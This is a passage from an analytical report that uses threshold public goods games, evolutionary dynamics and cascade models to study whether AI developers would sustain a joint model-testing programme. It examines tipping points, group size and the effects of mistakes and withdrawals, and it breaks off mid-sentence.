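| Is nobody contributing an equilibrium? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Probability that each contributes (best mixed equilibrium) | 28% | 80% | 72% |
| Probability that the programme works | 86% | 91% | 14% |
| Expected payoff of each developer | 8 | 7.45 | 0 |

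The gain sequence explains why M = 4 has two mixed equilibria and the others have one each. Peña and colleagues show that the number of solutions equals the number of times the sequence changes sign, or is smaller by an even number. With M = 4, the gains go from negative to positive and back to negative, so there are two solutions or none. With M = 1 or M = 6, the sign changes only once, so there is exactly one solution.

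Requiring every developer to contribute can be better than setting a lower threshold, even when the task does not need everyone. *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games* (Bolle, 2014) compares the mixed equilibria of a threshold game with a rule that requires every player to contribute. If everyone obeys the rule, players who would have contributed with some probability are no worse off, and they generally gain when the task needs more than one contributor. In the example, each developer gets 8 under this rule instead of 7.45, because the two extra contributions reduce payoffs by less than the failures they prevent would.

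This advantage depends on reliable members. If each of six required contributors has a 5 percent chance of dropping out, the programme works only 74 percent of the time and each member's expected payoff is 5.35. With four named contributors and the same dropout risk, the expected payoff is 6.15 for each contributor and 8.15 for each of the two outsiders. For a task that needs only four contributors, a firm agreement on which four is better than unanimity, which is worth considering mainly when the developers can't agree on the four.

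### Developers of different sizes

In the pure equilibria, any developer whose cost is below its own benefit can be one of the four. An equilibrium could include a developer whose cost is 9 and leave out one whose cost is 1. But if three of the six had costs above 10, only three would be willing to contribute, and the programme could not start.

Some developers may be harder to replace than others. Bolle calls a player irreplaceable if the project cannot succeed without it, such as the United States in a NATO intervention in a large country. If one of the six developers were irreplaceable, perhaps because only its models had the abilities that most needed testing, the number of working arrangements would fall from 15 to 10. All ten would include that developer, so it could never free ride on a working programme. Although it could end the programme by withdrawing, its expected payoff in a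 mixed equilibrium would be only 0, because that is what it gets by staying out.

Large and small members may be unable to contribute to the same project. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (Chen, Tao and Yu, 2021) studies a game in which each player contributes everything it has or nothing, and the reward from a successful project grows with the total contributed. In one example, ten players have 2 units each and five have 5 units each. The project needs 12 units, and every player receives 0.35 times the total if it succeeds. A small player has reason to contribute only if the total is below 14, since otherwise the project would succeed without it. A large player recovers its 5 units only if the total is at least 14.3. Six small players or three large ones can therefore run the project, but no equilibrium has contributors of both sizes.

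Chen and colleagues also prove that deciding whether such a game has any successful equilibrium is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large group. But with six developers, an analyst can check all 64 combinations of who contributes.

Wealth can also change the threshold. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *A generalized public goods game*, calculate the threshold by dividing the project's cost by the most one member can give and rounding up. A project that costs 8 needs four contributors if each can give 2, three if each can give 3, and one if each can give 8. In one set of their simulations, the share of players who cooperated fell from about 72 percent when the project needed six contributors to 11 percent when it needed one. Part of this fall is harmless because fewer contributors were necessary, but richer members also have more reason to wait for each other to contribute.

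Against common sense, the mixed equilibrium of a two-player volunteer's dilemma has the developer with the lower cost volunteering less often. Each player's probability has to make the other indifferent, so it depends on the other's cost and not on its own. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann 1993) tested this with students who each faced the choice once. In one version, volunteering cost one player 10 and the other 50, and the good was worth 100 to each. In the mixed equilibrium, the low-cost player stays out half the time and the high-cost player only 10 percent of the time. In the experiment, 5 percent of the low-cost players and 81 percent of the high-cost players stayed out. Most of them seem to have treated the difference in costs as a sign of who should act. Visible cost differences between developers may therefore help settle who contributes, with the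 burden falling on the developer whose cost is lowest.

### Playing the game repeatedly

Developers release new models every few months, so they would face this choice many times and could take turns contributing. If the six form three pairs and a different pair rests each year, every developer contributes two years out of three and gets 8.67 a year on average. This needs no threat of punishment, because all four contributors are pivotal each year.

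Threats can also preserve slack. Suppose all six contribute and understand that everyone will stop for good if anyone leaves. A developer that stays gets 8 every year, while one that leaves gets 10 once and then nothing. If it values next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's, it stays when 8/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, or when δ is at least 0.2, a condition that even a very impatient developer would meet. But if one left anyway, carrying out the threat would end a programme that could have survived the loss. The remaining five would each give up 8 a year to punish one departure, so they would be tempted to carry on. A developer that expects them to carry on gains by leaving.

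Repetition also makes bad outcomes possible. All six developers can contribute nothing year after year, since one that started alone would only lose 2. With the same threat, patient developers could settle into running the programme only one year in ten, for an average of 0.8 a year. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that if players are patient enough, almost any pattern that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. The same four developers might contribute every year while the other two never do. Any of the four could leave in protest, but it would give up 8 for every year in which neither of the other two took its place.

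## Find the tipping point below which cooperation collapses

The Nash equilibria show where developers could settle, but not which outcome they would reach from a given starting point. In the example, a group with four contributors is stable, and so is a group with none. To predict which of these a group will approach, an analyst needs an assumption about how players revise their choices.

Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced to biology in the 1970s, studies such revisions without requiring players to be rational. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) describes two interpretations of it. In the genetic interpretation, individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring. In the cultural one, which suits companies better, players copy others that are doing better than they are.

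### The replicator equation

Imagine a large number of companies that join testing programmes of six at random each year, and let p be the share of companies that contribute. The replicator equation gives the speed at which this share changes:

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × g(p).

Here g(p) is the gain function, the average payoff of contributors minus that of companies that stay out. The share grows when g(p) is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The factor p(1 − p) slows the change when nearly all companies make the same choice, because a company then rarely meets one that chose differently. Traulsen and Hauert note that players follow this equation if they imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the payoff they expect to gain.

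For a company with N − 1 partners in its programme, the gain from contributing is again B times the probability of being pivotal, minus c:

g(p) = B × [(N − 1)! / ((M − 1)!(N − M)!)] × p^(M − 1) × (1 − p)^(N − M) − c.

The part in square brackets is the number of ways to choose M − 1 contributors from the N − 1 partners, and the powers of p and 1 − p give the probability of each choice. In the example, there are 10 ways to choose three contributors from five partners, so g(p) = 100p³(1 − p)² − 2.

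This is zero at p = 0.37 and p = 0.80, the two mixed equilibria found earlier, and its sign shows which way the share moves. When 30 percent of companies contribute, contributors do worse than the others by 0.7 on average, and the share falls. At 50 percent they do better by 1.1, and the share rises. At 90 percent they do worse by 1.3, and the share falls again. A population that starts below 37 percent ends with no contributors, while one that starts between 37 and 100 percent ends near 80 percent.

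So 37 percent is the tipping point. Below it, a company that contributes will probably be one of too few to meet the threshold. The population is bistable, meaning it has two stable outcomes under the same conditions, and the one it reaches depends on where it starts.

*Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) reports this pattern in a slightly different game. One of its examples is a group hunt by lionesses in Namibia, in which two drive the prey towards one or two others lying in wait. The hunt fails with two lionesses, works with three and works even better with four. In the paper's model, too, the benefit keeps growing with each contributor beyond the threshold. If it grows fast enough, there is still a tipping point, but above it everyone ends up contributing.

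An analyst can read much of this from the gain sequence without solving the equation, which generally has no exact solution for groups larger than five. Peña and colleagues show that a population without contributors is stable if the first non-zero entry is negative, and a population in which everyone contributes is stable if the last non-zero entry is positive. In the example, −2, −2, −2, 8, −2, −2, both entries are negative, so of these two populations only the one without contributors is stable. If the programme refunded contributions whenever it fell short, the first three entries would be 0, the first non-zero entry would be 8, and there would be no tipping point.

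### How the threshold moves the tipping point

The table gives the results for every possible threshold in a group of six, with the benefit still at 10. The tipping points and stable shares are for a cost of 2.

| Contributors needed (M) | Tipping point | Stable share of contributors | Cost above which nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 28% | 10 |
| 2 | 5% | 46% | 4.10 |
| 3 | 20% | 63% | 3.46 |
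| 4 | 37% | 80% | 3.46 |
| 5 | 54% | 95% | 4.10 |
| 6 | 72% | 100% | 10 |

A higher threshold makes cooperation harder to start but leads to more contributors once it starts. Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, found the same pattern in a game where the contributors split a fixed total cost.

When one contributor is enough, there is no tipping point, because a company gains by contributing when nobody else does. The share of companies that contribute grows from any starting level above zero but stops at 28 percent. When all six are needed, the rest join only if more than 72 percent of companies contribute at the start.

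Cooperation survives the highest costs at the two ends of the table. A company can be sure that it is pivotal if M is 1 and nobody else contributes, or if M is 6 and everybody else does. For thresholds in between, companies that join programmes at random can never be sure that they are pivotal.

The same pattern can also occur without a sharp step. Peña and colleagues show that any S-shaped benefit with a constant cost gives at most one tipping point and one stable share above it. For the S-curve used earlier for incident reports, the tipping point is again 37 percent and the stable share is 78 percent. But cooperation disappears at a cost of about 2.5 instead of 3.46, because a contribution on that curve adds at most 4 to each company's benefit, compared with 10 for the step.

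### Why a small rise in cost can end cooperation

With M = 4, raising the cost has little effect at first, then a very large one. The last column gives the proportion of current contributors who would have to leave at the same time to bring the population down to its tipping point.

| Cost c | Tipping point | Stable share of contributors | Programmes that succeed | Departures that reach the tipping point |
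|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 88% | 97% | 70% |
| 2 | 37% | 80% | 91% | 54% |
| 3 | 48% | 71% | 76% | 32% |
| 3.4 | 56% | 64% | 62% | 12% |
| 3.5 | None | 0% | 0% | – |

As the cost rises, the stable share falls and the tipping point rises until they meet at 60 percent, when the cost reaches 3.46. This cost is the limit found earlier for developers that can't agree on roles. Lowering the benefit has the same effect. With the cost at 2, cooperation collapses if the benefit drops below 5.79.

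Souza and colleagues prove that a critical ratio of cost to benefit exists whenever the threshold is above one and below the group size. Peña and colleagues extend this result to costs that vary in any way with the number of contributors.

If a new legal requirement raises the cost from 3.4 to 3.5 and contributions collapse, repealing the requirement won't restore them. A share of 64 percent would be stable again, but the actual share is zero, far below the tipping point of 56 percent. Even if the cost fell to 1, about 26 percent of companies would have to start contributing at roughly the same time for cooperation to recover. A company that contributes alone always loses the whole cost, so lowering the cost can't restart cooperation by itself unless the private benefits of testing exceed its cost.

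Reversing the cost increase quickly could still work, because the decline starts slowly. With the cost at 3.5 and 60 percent of companies contributing, contributors' payoff is only 0.04 lower than that of non-contributors. At 40 percent, it is 1.2 lower. If the cost returned to 2 while more than 37 percent were still contributing, the share would climb back to 80 percent. But the small initial difference would be easy to miss, and by the time it was obvious, the share could be close to the tipping point.

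The last column of the table suggests that a better warning sign is the share of contributors that cooperation can suddenly lose and still survive. At a cost of 2, it survives losing half of them, but at 3.4 it does not survive losing one in seven. A programme can therefore become much more fragile while most of its members are still taking part.

### When the benefit varies

Later models let the value of contributions change. In *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each group has some chance of synergy, where every contribution adds more than the one before, and otherwise has diminishing returns. A population can end with everyone contributing, nobody contributing or a stable mixture. Under some conditions, everyone ends up contributing only if the starting share of contributors is above a critical level. Below that level, the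 population ends with either no contributors or a mixture, depending on the conditions. Simulations with 10,000 players confirmed the critical level that the equations predicted. The effect of synergy can outweigh that of diminishing returns even when fewer than half of the groups have synergy, because increasing returns grow without limit as contributors join, while diminishing returns level off.

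In *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make these chances depend on what the players do. As the share of contributors grows, diminishing returns become more likely and synergy less likely. Under some conditions, this feedback makes the share of contributors rise and fall in a lasting cycle. Under others, nobody contributes in the end, even though contribution by everyone would have been stable if the chances were fixed. Something similar might happen to joint testing if a few years without accidents persuaded developers that the tests were no longer worth much.

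### Copying rivals or weighing one's own alternative

All these results assume a large population, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and they might all belong to the same programme. Within a single programme, a developer that doesn't contribute always earns c more than one that does.

If the six developers in the example copy whoever is doing better, the programme fails. With four contributors, each gets 8 and sees the two outsiders getting 10. One contributor copies them and leaves, which ends the programme. The remaining three now get −2 while the others get 0, so they leave too. Starting with more than four contributors does not prevent this. If all six contribute and one leaves for any reason, it gets 10 while the other five still get 8, and they copy it one after another. Pacheco and colleagues show that when the group is the whole population, contributors do worse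 than non-contributors whether or not there is a threshold.

The outcome is different if each developer compares its payoff with what it would have received had it made the other choice, a rule called introspection dynamics. In *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026), a player makes this comparison with all other players' choices held fixed, then switches with a probability that depends on the difference. Suppose for now that a developer switches only when it would gain.

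| Contributors | What a contributor would do | What an outsider would do | Where the group ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | Leave (10 instead of 8) | Stay out (10 instead of 8) | 4 contributors |
| 4 | Stay (8 instead of 0) | Stay out (10 instead of 8) | 4 contributors |
| 3 | Leave (0 instead of −2) | Join (8 instead of 0) | 4 or 0 contributors |
| 1 or 2 | Leave (0 instead of −2) | Stay out (0 instead of −2) | 0 contributors |

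The tipping point for a single group is therefore three contributors. At that point, the outcome depends on which developer acts first. If a contributor leaves, the group falls to two and the programme ends, but if an outsider joins, the programme works again. If each of the six developers is equally likely to act first, the programme recovers half the time.

*The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) distinguishes extrinsic rules, which are based on other players' payoffs, from intrinsic rules, which are based on a player's own possible payoffs or goals. It proves that purely extrinsic rules put an upper limit on the probability of cooperation, and shows that intrinsic rules can raise the probability above that limit. The players in its model differ, which makes copying riskier, because an action that gives one player a high payoff may give another a low one. A small AI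 company could therefore do badly by copying a large one.

The advantage of intrinsic rules depends on the threshold, though. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) studies players who compare their payoff with their own target. In a threshold game, this rule is more likely than imitation to promote cooperation when the threshold is close to the group size, but imitation can be more likely to do so when the threshold is low.

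It is not obvious which rule AI developers would follow. A company that considers only its own payoff would see that leaving a group of four lowers that payoff by 8, however well the outsiders are doing. But a company that cares mainly about its position relative to its rivals may leave anyway, because it goes from 2 behind the outsiders to level with them, and from level with the other contributors to 2 ahead. In 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton called this kind of behavior "spite", because the individual harms itself in order to harm others more. The more developers see AI as a race in which only the winner profits, the more they resemble the second company.

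Souza and colleagues give the example of an Amish community building a church. Everyone is called on to help and everyone benefits, so their model predicts that nobody will contribute, but the churches get built. The researchers suggest that communities often use enforcement, which the model leaves out.

### Small populations

A population somewhat larger than one group falls between these extremes. Suppose each year twelve companies divide at random into two programmes of six, and companies copy those that do better. A contributor ends up 2 behind a non-contributor in the same programme. It can end up ahead of a non-contributor only if its own programme succeeds and the non-contributor's programme fails. The probability that any two of the twelve companies are in different programmes is 6/11, or about 55 percent.

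In general, if groups of N form at random from a population of Z companies, the gain from contributing, as a copier sees it, is

B × [(Z − N)/(Z − 1)] × P − c,

where P is the probability that a contribution decides the result when the two companies are in different groups. The fraction in brackets is 0 when the group is the whole population. It is 55 percent with 12 companies and 92 percent with 60, and it approaches 100 percent as the population grows, which brings back the replicator equation.

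With twelve companies, contributors do better on average than non-contributors only when six, seven or eight companies contribute. The large-population formula would give a range of five to nine. The highest cost at which contributors can still do better is 2.60 with twelve companies, compared with 3.46 under the formula. Souza and colleagues similarly found that, in a population of 50 with a threshold of five, the range in which contributors did better narrowed as groups got larger.

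A small population also cannot stay mixed indefinitely if its members only copy one another. Chance eventually brings every company to the same choice, which leaves no other choice to copy. Traulsen and Hauert note that where the replicator equation predicts a stable mixture, the average time until all members make the same choice grows exponentially with population size. The 80 percent mixture could therefore last a very long time among thousands of companies, but not among twelve.

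### Mistakes

Real companies misjudge their interests, and a common way to model this is the Fermi rule, which takes its name from statistical physics. If switching would change a company's payoff by d, it switches with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where β measures how reliably the company follows its interests. If β is 0, companies choose at random, and if β is very large, they almost never make mistakes. With β = 1, a company that considers a change takes one that gains it 2 with a probability of 88 percent, and one that loses it 2 with a probability of 12 percent.

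We can therefore compare the two ways of deciding at the same level of error. Suppose a single group of six starts with four contributors and β is 1. If the developers compare themselves with each other in random pairs and copy by this rule, they have a 98 percent chance of ending with no contributors. If they weigh their own alternatives by the same rule, the programme works 98 percent of the time in the long run.

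Mistakes can also move a group from one equilibrium to another. A working programme ends if one of its four contributors leaves by mistake, which lowers its payoff by B − c = 8, and no outsider replaces it. A failed programme restarts if three developers join by mistake in close succession and a fourth then sees that it is pivotal. The three mistakes reduce payoffs by c each, or 6 in total. Under the Fermi rule, mistakes are much rarer when they reduce payoffs more, so restarting is more likely than collapse and the group spends most of its time with a working programme.

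The balance shifts when (M − 1)c = B − c, which simplifies to B = Mc. In the example, this happens at a cost of 2.5. If β is 3, a developer takes a step that lowers its payoff by 2 only about once in 400 times. The programme then works more than 99.9 percent of the time at a cost of 2, but only 4 percent of the time at a cost of 3.

Whether a cost of 3 is safe therefore depends on what the developers know and how long the programme has to last. The limit is 10 if they can see who contributes and make no mistakes, 3.46 if they have to guess, and 2.5 over a very long period with rare mistakes. But when mistakes are rare, a group can stay in either equilibrium for longer than the industry is likely to exist in its current form, so for most practical purposes the equilibrium it starts in matters more than the long-run average.

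These last calculations assume identical developers. Myatt and Wallace (2008), in *When Does One Bad Apple Spoil the Barrel?*, study a similar threshold game with noisy choices, in which players can differ. They find that long-run success depends partly on how players' costs relate to the value they place on the good. The working-paper version adds that one extra player, a "bad apple", can destabilise a team that had been succeeding.

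## Compare one large group with several smaller or overlapping ones

Developers can often choose how large a group to form. Two dozen companies could run one joint programme, or eight programmes of three. Group size matters because a single contribution is more likely to decide the result in a small group.

The table again assumes a large number of companies that join groups at random. A group succeeds if at least two thirds of its members contribute. Contributing costs a company 2, and each member of a successful group receives 10.

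| Group size (N) | Contributors needed (M) | Tipping point | Stable share of contributors | Programmes that succeed | Cost above which nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11% | 89% | 96% | 5.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 80% | 91% | 3.46 |
| 12 | 8 | 54% | 72% | 78% | 2.44 |
| 24 | 16 | None | 0% | 0% | 1.73 |

In a group of 24, a contribution decides the result at most 17 percent of the time, but a contribution that costs 2 is worthwhile only if it does so at least 20 percent of the time. In a group of three, a contribution can decide the result up to half the time. But small groups also look better in the table because it assumes that each one produces its own benefit whatever happens in the others, which isn't true of many kinds of joint testing.

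### Perceived risk and strict requirements

*Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) studies group size using a model of collective risk motivated by climate agreements. Each player starts with an endowment, and contributors give up a fixed fraction of it. If fewer than M members of a group contribute, then with probability r, the perceived risk, all of them lose what they have left. The benefit B of meeting the threshold is therefore r times the endowment.

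Suppose each of the six developers has 10 at stake. If they think they would certainly lose all of it in a failure, the tipping point is 37 percent and the stable share is 80 percent, as before. If they put the risk of losing it at 75 percent, the tipping point rises to 44 percent and the stable share falls to 75 percent. If they put the risk below 58 percent, nobody contributes.

*Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* points out that perceived risk is unlikely to stay constant, because it changes with policy. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) adds players who can observe their situation and adapt to it, and finds that they do well when observing reduces their payoff only slightly.

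Santos and Pacheco compared groups of 4 to 48 players in a population of 50. Cooperation fell as groups grew, both when every group needed two contributors and when it needed half its members. With a fixed threshold, though, cooperation is harder to start in small groups. If four contributors are needed and the cost is 2, the tipping point is 58 percent in groups of four, 37 percent in groups of six and 18 percent in groups of twelve. The corresponding stable shares are 100, 80 and 38 percent. A strict requirement therefore helps only if cooperation can get past the tipping point. In the simulations, occasional random changes of choice carried populations past it when the risk was high.

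Real players belong to different numbers of groups, so Santos and Pacheco also put 500 players on a network where a few had many connections and most had few. Each player and its neighbours formed a group, which had seven members on average and needed three contributors. Large groups met this threshold easily, so the well-connected players at their centres earned more. When those players contributed, members of small groups copied them, which helped those groups succeed. At high risk, the stable share of contributors rose considerably and the tipping point fell slightly. The advantage was smaller when larger groups needed more contributors. A later review, *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos, 2014), reports that it disappeared at lower risk.

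### Norms for AI research

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, by the philosophers Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni, applies almost the same game to ethical guidelines for AI research. A survey had found at least 84 guideline documents, most of them voluntary. The players are researchers who either follow a proposed norm or ignore it, and a group is, for example, a laboratory or a university department.

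Each researcher has an endowment b, and following the norm costs a fraction of it. If too few members follow the norm, then with probability r everyone in the group loses a fraction m of their endowment. In this report's notation, B is b × r × m, c is the cost fraction times b, and M is the number of members that makes up the required share of the group, rounded up to a whole number. An endowment of 20, a 50 percent risk of losing everything, a cost of one tenth and a required share of 60 percent reproduce the running example.

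LaCroix and Mohseni simulated a population of 100 in groups of up to 20. Players copied each other by the Fermi rule and sometimes changed their choice at random. There were four kinds of outcome:

- Ignoring the norm is the only stable outcome.
- Both universal defection and a mixture are stable, but the population spends most of its time near universal defection.
- The same two outcomes are stable, but the population spends most of its time near the mixture.
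- Everyone follows the norm, which happens only in rare circumstances.

As the second outcome shows, finding a stable mixture isn't enough, because a population may rarely reach it or may not stay there long.

In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, cooperation was more likely when its cost was lower and when r × m, the probability of a loss times its size, was higher. Only the product matters, so a 1 percent chance of losing everything motivates players no more than a certain loss of 1 percent. Success was usually less likely when a larger share of the group had to cooperate. Smaller groups made cooperation more likely, and LaCroix and Mohseni considered the size of this effect perhaps their most surprising result. A researcher's influence on the group's result falls as the group grows, from complete control in a group of one to almost none in a very large group.

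Cooperation generally becomes less favourable as group size increases, as the first table shows. The paper offers a proof that this happens with every increase, but that claim is too strong because thresholds are whole numbers. If half the members must contribute, a group of four needs two contributors and a group of five needs three. When 80 percent of a large population contributes, one more contribution decides the result about 10 percent of the time in groups of four and 15 percent in groups of five.

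LaCroix and Mohseni draw five morals:

1. Lowering the cost of cooperation makes success more likely.
2. Small, decentralised groups may help to sustain cooperation.
3. Voluntary participation may help it spread, because people willing to cooperate can find each other. This is an inference, since the simulations form groups at random.
4. It is important to estimate the risks and consequences of failure accurately. They add that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it.
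5. Combining many proposals may undermine all of them.

To illustrate the fifth moral, suppose each of six developers has a 90 percent chance of accepting any one testing commitment, and each decision is independent. The chance that at least four accept a single commitment is 98 percent. If three commitments came as a package, each developer would have a 73 percent chance of accepting all of them, and the chance that at least four would do so falls to 80 percent.

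LaCroix and Mohseni apply these lessons to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which was then drafting a recommendation on AI ethics for its 193 member states. They advise UNESCO to begin with a few modest commitments and let states decide how to carry them out. They describe their results as tentative hypotheses that need experimental evidence.

### Does dividing six developers help?

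The second moral does not apply well to frontier developers. There are only a few of them, and an untested model can harm people far outside its developer's group, whereas in the simulations each group's success or failure affects only its own members.

Suppose the six developers split into two groups of three, each needing two contributors. The table compares this with a single group under different assumptions about who benefits. The benefit is 10 if everything succeeds, and the cost is still 2.

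| Arrangement | Tipping point | Cost above which nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|
| One group of six, any four needed | 37% | 3.46 |
| Two groups, each benefiting only its own members | 11% | 5.00 |
| Two groups, each adding 5 to everyone's benefit | 28% | 2.50 |
| Two groups, no benefit to anyone unless both succeed | 44% | 3.30 |
| One group or two, all six needed | 72% | 10 |

Dividing the developers into two groups helps a great deal when each group's benefit stays within the group. When each group provides half of a common benefit, cooperation starts more easily but survives only at lower costs. When everyone depends on both groups, division is slightly worse than keeping one group, because the programme still needs four of the six developers but now needs two from each group. Only 9 of the 15 possible sets of four meet that condition. If all six must contribute, as with a weakest-link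 good, division makes no difference.

Small groups have another advantage if developers copy whoever is doing better. In a single group of six, a contributor earns 2 less than a developer that stays out, so copying ends the programme. If the six regroup at random into threes and each group benefits only its own members, contributors earn more on average than developers that stay out whenever two, three or four of the six contribute. But if the benefits reach all six, a contributor again earns 2 less, however the developers are grouped.

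Other studies of group size have conflicting results, probably in part because they assume the benefit grows in different ways. *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size* (2016) reports that larger groups contributed less and found a common target harder to reach unless punishment was certain. Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, found that larger groups cooperated more in a public goods game but less in a many-player prisoner's dilemma. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (2011) cites experiments in which groups of 40 or 100 provided public goods more efficiently than groups of 4 or 10. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, cooperation is high in small groups, falls in medium-sized ones and rises again in large ones, where increasing returns can build up further. If pooled incident reports became much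 more useful with each new member, one large group could be better than several small ones.

### When pairs and larger groups mix

Developers may test each other's models in pairs while also belonging to a larger programme. The larger programme is a higher-order interaction, meaning that payoffs depend on what the whole group does and can't be calculated by adding up the payoffs from each pair. If a developer's payoff came only from separate two-player games, each additional contributor would change the developer's gain from contributing by the same amount, so the gain could change sign at most once, but in the running example it changes sign twice.

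*Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) studies a population that plays a mixture of two-player and three-player games. The players in each game share its benefit equally, and each contribution adds a fixed multiple of what the previous one added. Returns diminish if the multiple is below 1 and increase if it is above 1.

Suppose 80 percent of the games have two players and 20 percent have three. A player gives up 2 to contribute, and the first contribution to any game creates a total benefit of 4.4. In a two-player game, the second contribution adds half as much as the first, perhaps because the second tester finds many of the same flaws. In a three-player game, each contribution adds twice as much as the one before. The table shows what a player gains by contributing.

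| Others contributing | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in a pair | 0.2 | −0.9 | – |
| Gain in a group of three | −0.5 | 0.9 | 3.9 |

With pairs alone, the share of contributors would settle at 18 percent. With groups of three alone, everybody would end up contributing if the share started above a tipping point of 17 percent, and nobody would if it started below. In the mixture, the share settles at 24 percent if it starts below a tipping point of 76 percent, and everyone ends up contributing if it starts above. An industry with a few successful exchanges between pairs of developers could therefore get stuck at partial cooperation, even though full cooperation would last once reached.

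Llabrés and colleagues show that this happens only if one kind of game has diminishing returns and the other has increasing returns. Even then, it can be limited to a narrow range of benefits. In this example, the first contribution has to create a benefit between 4.29 and 4.44. Below that range nobody contributes in the end, and above it everyone does. The example shows that players can get stuck at partial cooperation, but it's weak evidence that AI developers are stuck there.

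The researchers also simulated networks of 2,400 players with overlapping games. Cooperation spread more easily when a few players took part in many games, especially if the first contributors were among them. It spread even more easily when the players with the most two-player games also had the most three-player games. This suggests recruiting the developers with the most partnerships first.

However, such network results depend on who copies whom. Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, point out that many models let players copy only their direct neighbours, although players also play with their neighbours' neighbours. When Peña and Rochat let players copy everyone they played with, cooperation fell in networks with a few highly connected players. Their game was linear, so the effect could be different in a threshold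 game.

### An experiment on Ostrom's polycentric approach

The political economist Elinor Ostrom argued that many local efforts could do more against climate change than waiting for a single global treaty. She called this approach polycentric, meaning it has many centres of decision-making. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* (Milinski and Marotzke, 2022) tested the idea with 396 German students in groups of nine.

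Each student received €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the nine students in a group paid in at least €180, an average of €20 each, they kept the rest of their money. If they fell short, they had a 90 percent chance of losing it. Ten groups played undivided. Another twelve were split into three subgroups of three, each with its own target of €60. Each member of a subgroup received a reward that rose from €0.50 if the subgroup reached €52 to €8 if it reached €60, whether or not all nine met the overall target.

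The groups with subgroups and rewards paid in significantly more than €180 on average, and significantly more than the undivided groups, whose payments did not differ significantly from €180. Milinski and Marotzke report an improvement of about 30 percent in reaching the overall target. Players in the divided groups paid nothing in 2.1 of the ten rounds on average, compared with 3.0 in the undivided groups.

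The groups in this comparison differ in two ways, because the undivided groups had neither subgroups nor rewards. Ten other groups had subgroups without rewards, and their members paid nothing in 2.4 rounds on average. Much of the improvement in this measure may therefore come from the subgroups, but Milinski and Marotzke do not report a direct test of this. The rewards were also generous, averaging €6.40 per player.

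In the last twelve groups, two members of a subgroup could vote to fine another subgroup. A fine cost each member of the fined subgroup €2 and each member of the subgroup that imposed it €0.50. Players imposed about nine fines per game, but total contributions were no higher than in subgroups without fines. After a fine, free riders briefly paid more, while members who had already paid their share resented it and paid less.

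Pacheco and colleagues' review had predicted that local penalties would work much better than global ones. In their model, a group is safe if it meets its own threshold, and penalties fall on the free riders in that group. In the experiment, all nine players depended on the same target, and each fine applied to everyone in a subgroup. The failure of fines is therefore evidence against punishing a whole testing group for one member's behaviour, but not against penalising individual developers.

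### Where smaller testing groups would leave gaps

Regional or topic-specific groups would help most when a few developers can do useful work by themselves and keep much of the benefit. For example, developers that serve the same countries could test how their models handle local languages. A group working on biological misuse could include only developers whose models are capable enough to need the tests. Either group could continue if the other failed.

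Some tasks require a minimum number of developers, regardless of the group's size. If an evaluator needs access to four companies' models to keep its findings anonymous, two groups of three will both fail, even if all six developers contribute. Separate groups may also pay for the same tests twice, or miss a pattern visible only in their combined incident reports.

The most serious gap is a developer that belongs to no group. Two regional groups could each test all their members' models and still leave the public exposed to the model of a company outside both, because their rules don't apply to it. Bodnar and Salathé (2012), in *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions*, model players who share a resource over a wide area but can punish free riders only nearby. Local punishment protects the resource only if it reaches far enough, and a small change in reach can decide whether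 it does. They measure reach by the probability that two randomly chosen players can punish each other. For six developers in two separate groups of three, that probability is only 40 percent.

Overlapping groups can spread test methods and warnings further, because a shared member can pass them from one group to another. But if that member leaves both groups, each loses a contributor at the same time.

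## Trace how one withdrawal leads to the next

Developers differ in how many partners they need. One may keep testing even if most of its rivals quit, while another leaves as soon as a single rival does. Models that treat developers as identical can show that a programme will shrink, but not the order in which developers leave. A sociologist's model, first illustrated with riots, accounts for these differences.

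### Granovetter's threshold model

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

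If we replace the person with threshold 1 with another person with threshold 2, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the crowds differ by only one person.

The result can also jump when thresholds follow a bell curve. If the average threshold is 25, about six people riot when the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly everyone does when it is just over.

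Granovetter adapted the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose thresholds were for leaving a neighbourhood. The equivalent for joint testing is a developer's exit condition, the smallest number of other contributors with which it is willing to stay. To trace a cascade, a chain in which each withdrawal makes leaving worthwhile for another developer:

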